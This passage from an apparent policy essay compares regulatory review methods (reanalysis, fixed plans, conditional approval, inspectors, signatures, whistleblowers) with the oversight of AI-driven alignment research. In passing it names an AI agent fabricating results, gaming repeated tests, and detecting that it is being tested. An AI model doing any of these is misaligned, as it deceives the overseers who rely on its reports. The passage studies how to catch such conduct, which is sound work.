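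Such a test would also show how often two AI reviewers miss the same errors. If each misses 10% of the planted errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If both miss the same 10%, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. A reviewer should measure this overlap before relying on a second model.

### Plans and conditions

A trial plan restricts a drug sponsor because the sponsor writes it before treating any patients and can't easily run the trial in secret first. An AI agent can easily run an alignment experiment in secret before the developer files a plan. In as many attempts as Claude made at reducing deception, even a useless method could pass a test by luck. If the developer then filed a plan to test that method on the same questions, it would probably pass again.

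To prevent this, the reviewer could keep some test questions secret until the developer has chosen its method. The reviewer could also compare the computing time the developer used with the time its reported experiments needed. A large gap would suggest unreported experiments. Brundage and colleagues include computing records among the evidence auditors might see. Early research often has to change direction, so it would make sense to require a fixed plan only for the final tests behind a safety claim.

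Approval with conditions works when the regulator can refuse and somebody checks that the company has met the conditions. The NRC could refuse Maine Yankee, but it attached 12 conditions to its approval of RELAP5YA and nobody checked that they were met. Alignment results need conditions too, because a finding might hold only for one version of a model, while a certain monitor is running, or until the developer trains the model on something new.

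Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Software could check some assumptions every minute, such as whether the monitor is on and whether the model is unchanged. Others, such as the assumption that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, would still need a named person to check them by a deadline.

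No US agency can refuse a frontier model yet, but a draft Senate bill would let the government block unsafe ones (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power that applied only just before release would come late, though, because developers use new models for internal research before releasing them.

### Inspectors, signatures and whistleblowers

Resident inspectors work well for the NRC partly because they have a legal right to daily access, which the METR staff at Anthropic lack. An AI reviewer would learn more from reading the logs than from walking around a building, though talking to staff would still help. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors attend meetings and have casual conversations with employees as well as examining the models.

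An inspector also has to understand the work they are inspecting. At Davis-Besse, an inspector didn't know about the NRC's own warnings on boric acid. Alignment is a young field with few experts, many of whom work for developers. Experience in aviation is a warning against letting them review their own company's work on the government's behalf. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator reported undue pressure from management. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

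A signed statement works if the person signing can find out the truth and has something to lose by getting it wrong. Company executives can be fined or imprisoned for certifying false accounts, but an AI system can't be punished this way, so a person has to sign for its work. No executive could honestly vouch for 10,000 studies that nobody had read. A narrower statement would be more useful, in which the executive certifies that the reviewer received every log and names the employee who checked each study behind the safety conclusion. The reviewer could then ask that employee how they checked it.

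Publishing reviews and disagreements would be one of the easiest features to copy. Massie's objections to aducanumab didn't stop its approval, but the FDA published them, so outsiders could judge the decision. METR already publishes its reviews, with redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors see the unredacted evidence and state whether the redactions are reasonable, while company boards and sometimes regulators get the full report. If several AI reviewers examine a study and one objects, the developer should keep that objection in the record.

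Whistleblowers may become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Dinesh Thakur could expose Ranbaxy because employees had seen its real records. Fraud in an ordinary laboratory usually needs several people's help, but if an AI agent fabricates a result, there may be no human witness. Employees could still reveal that managers ignored a warning or hid a failed test, so protecting them is worthwhile. Paying whistleblowers would require a new law and penalties large enough to fund the rewards.

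### Who should do the reviewing?

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system modelled mainly on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. This would address late approval, but only if somebody can write the requirements. The paper lists writing them and designing reliable experiments to test them among the proposal's main difficulties.

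Daniel Carpenter, who also studied the FDA's review deadlines, was more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argued that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI poorly. One reason is that a model is hard to define as a product, because its developer can keep changing it and other companies can build on it, whereas a drug has a fixed formula. The harms are also too uncertain to assign reliable probabilities. These are good reasons not to expect an AI regulator to be as confident as the FDA, but they don't rule out making developers wait for an outside review.

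In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk US industries to work out whether governments or private firms should do the checking. Public bodies tended to do more of the work when the possible harm was great, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and the checks were expensive. The researchers therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models, including those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit security and company procedures under public supervision. A large country might need hundreds of public staff for this.

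Stein and colleagues describe how these industries divide the work, but acknowledge that their study doesn't show whether the division is effective. The NRC did its own reviews at Davis-Besse and still missed the corrosion. But the study's recommendation makes sense for alignment research, where the most important evidence is also the most sensitive.

Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors a larger role, partly because governments struggle to match industry salaries. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels aren't yet technically feasible. They also want a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors, rules to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the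 companies they check. The Gujarat experiment supports the last two ideas.

Recent US policy has moved toward audits faster than toward approval:

- *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, supports California's disclosure law but says the state needs better ways to assess models and must prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.
- In September 2026 California also set up a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).
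- A federal bill from June 2026 would require audits of four leading developers twice a year, but would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Reviewers of alignment research would need this information to know which studies to examine most closely.

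In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The promises are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have much the same incentives as those in Gujarat before the experiment. The Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). But accountants can confirm a company's cash balance with its bank, while alignment auditors often have no outside party who can confirm what a company tells them.

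### The eight features compared

| Feature | What makes it work | Does AI research meet the condition? | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data and reanalysis | Complete records and a meaningful endpoint | Records yes, endpoint no | Well for single experiments, poorly for overall safety |
| Reviewer's own tools | Tools that don't share the company's errors | Often not, if reviewers use similar models | Partly, after tests with planted errors |
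| Plans fixed before results | The company can't try out the test first | No, because attempts are cheap | Yes, with secret test questions and computing records |
| Approval with tracked conditions | Power to refuse, and someone who checks | No US power to refuse, but software can track many conditions | Tracking now, approval only with a new law |
| On-site access | A legal right of entry and expert inspectors | Access is voluntary and experts are few | Partly |
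| Signed personal responsibility | The signer can learn the truth and faces a penalty | Only for narrow statements | Yes, for complete logs and named checkers |
| Published reviews and dissents | Reviewers can publish without the company's consent | Partly, because developers can require redactions | Well |
| Protected and paid whistleblowers | Employees see the wrongdoing, and penalties fund rewards | Fewer witnesses and no reward programme | Protection yes, rewards only with a new law |
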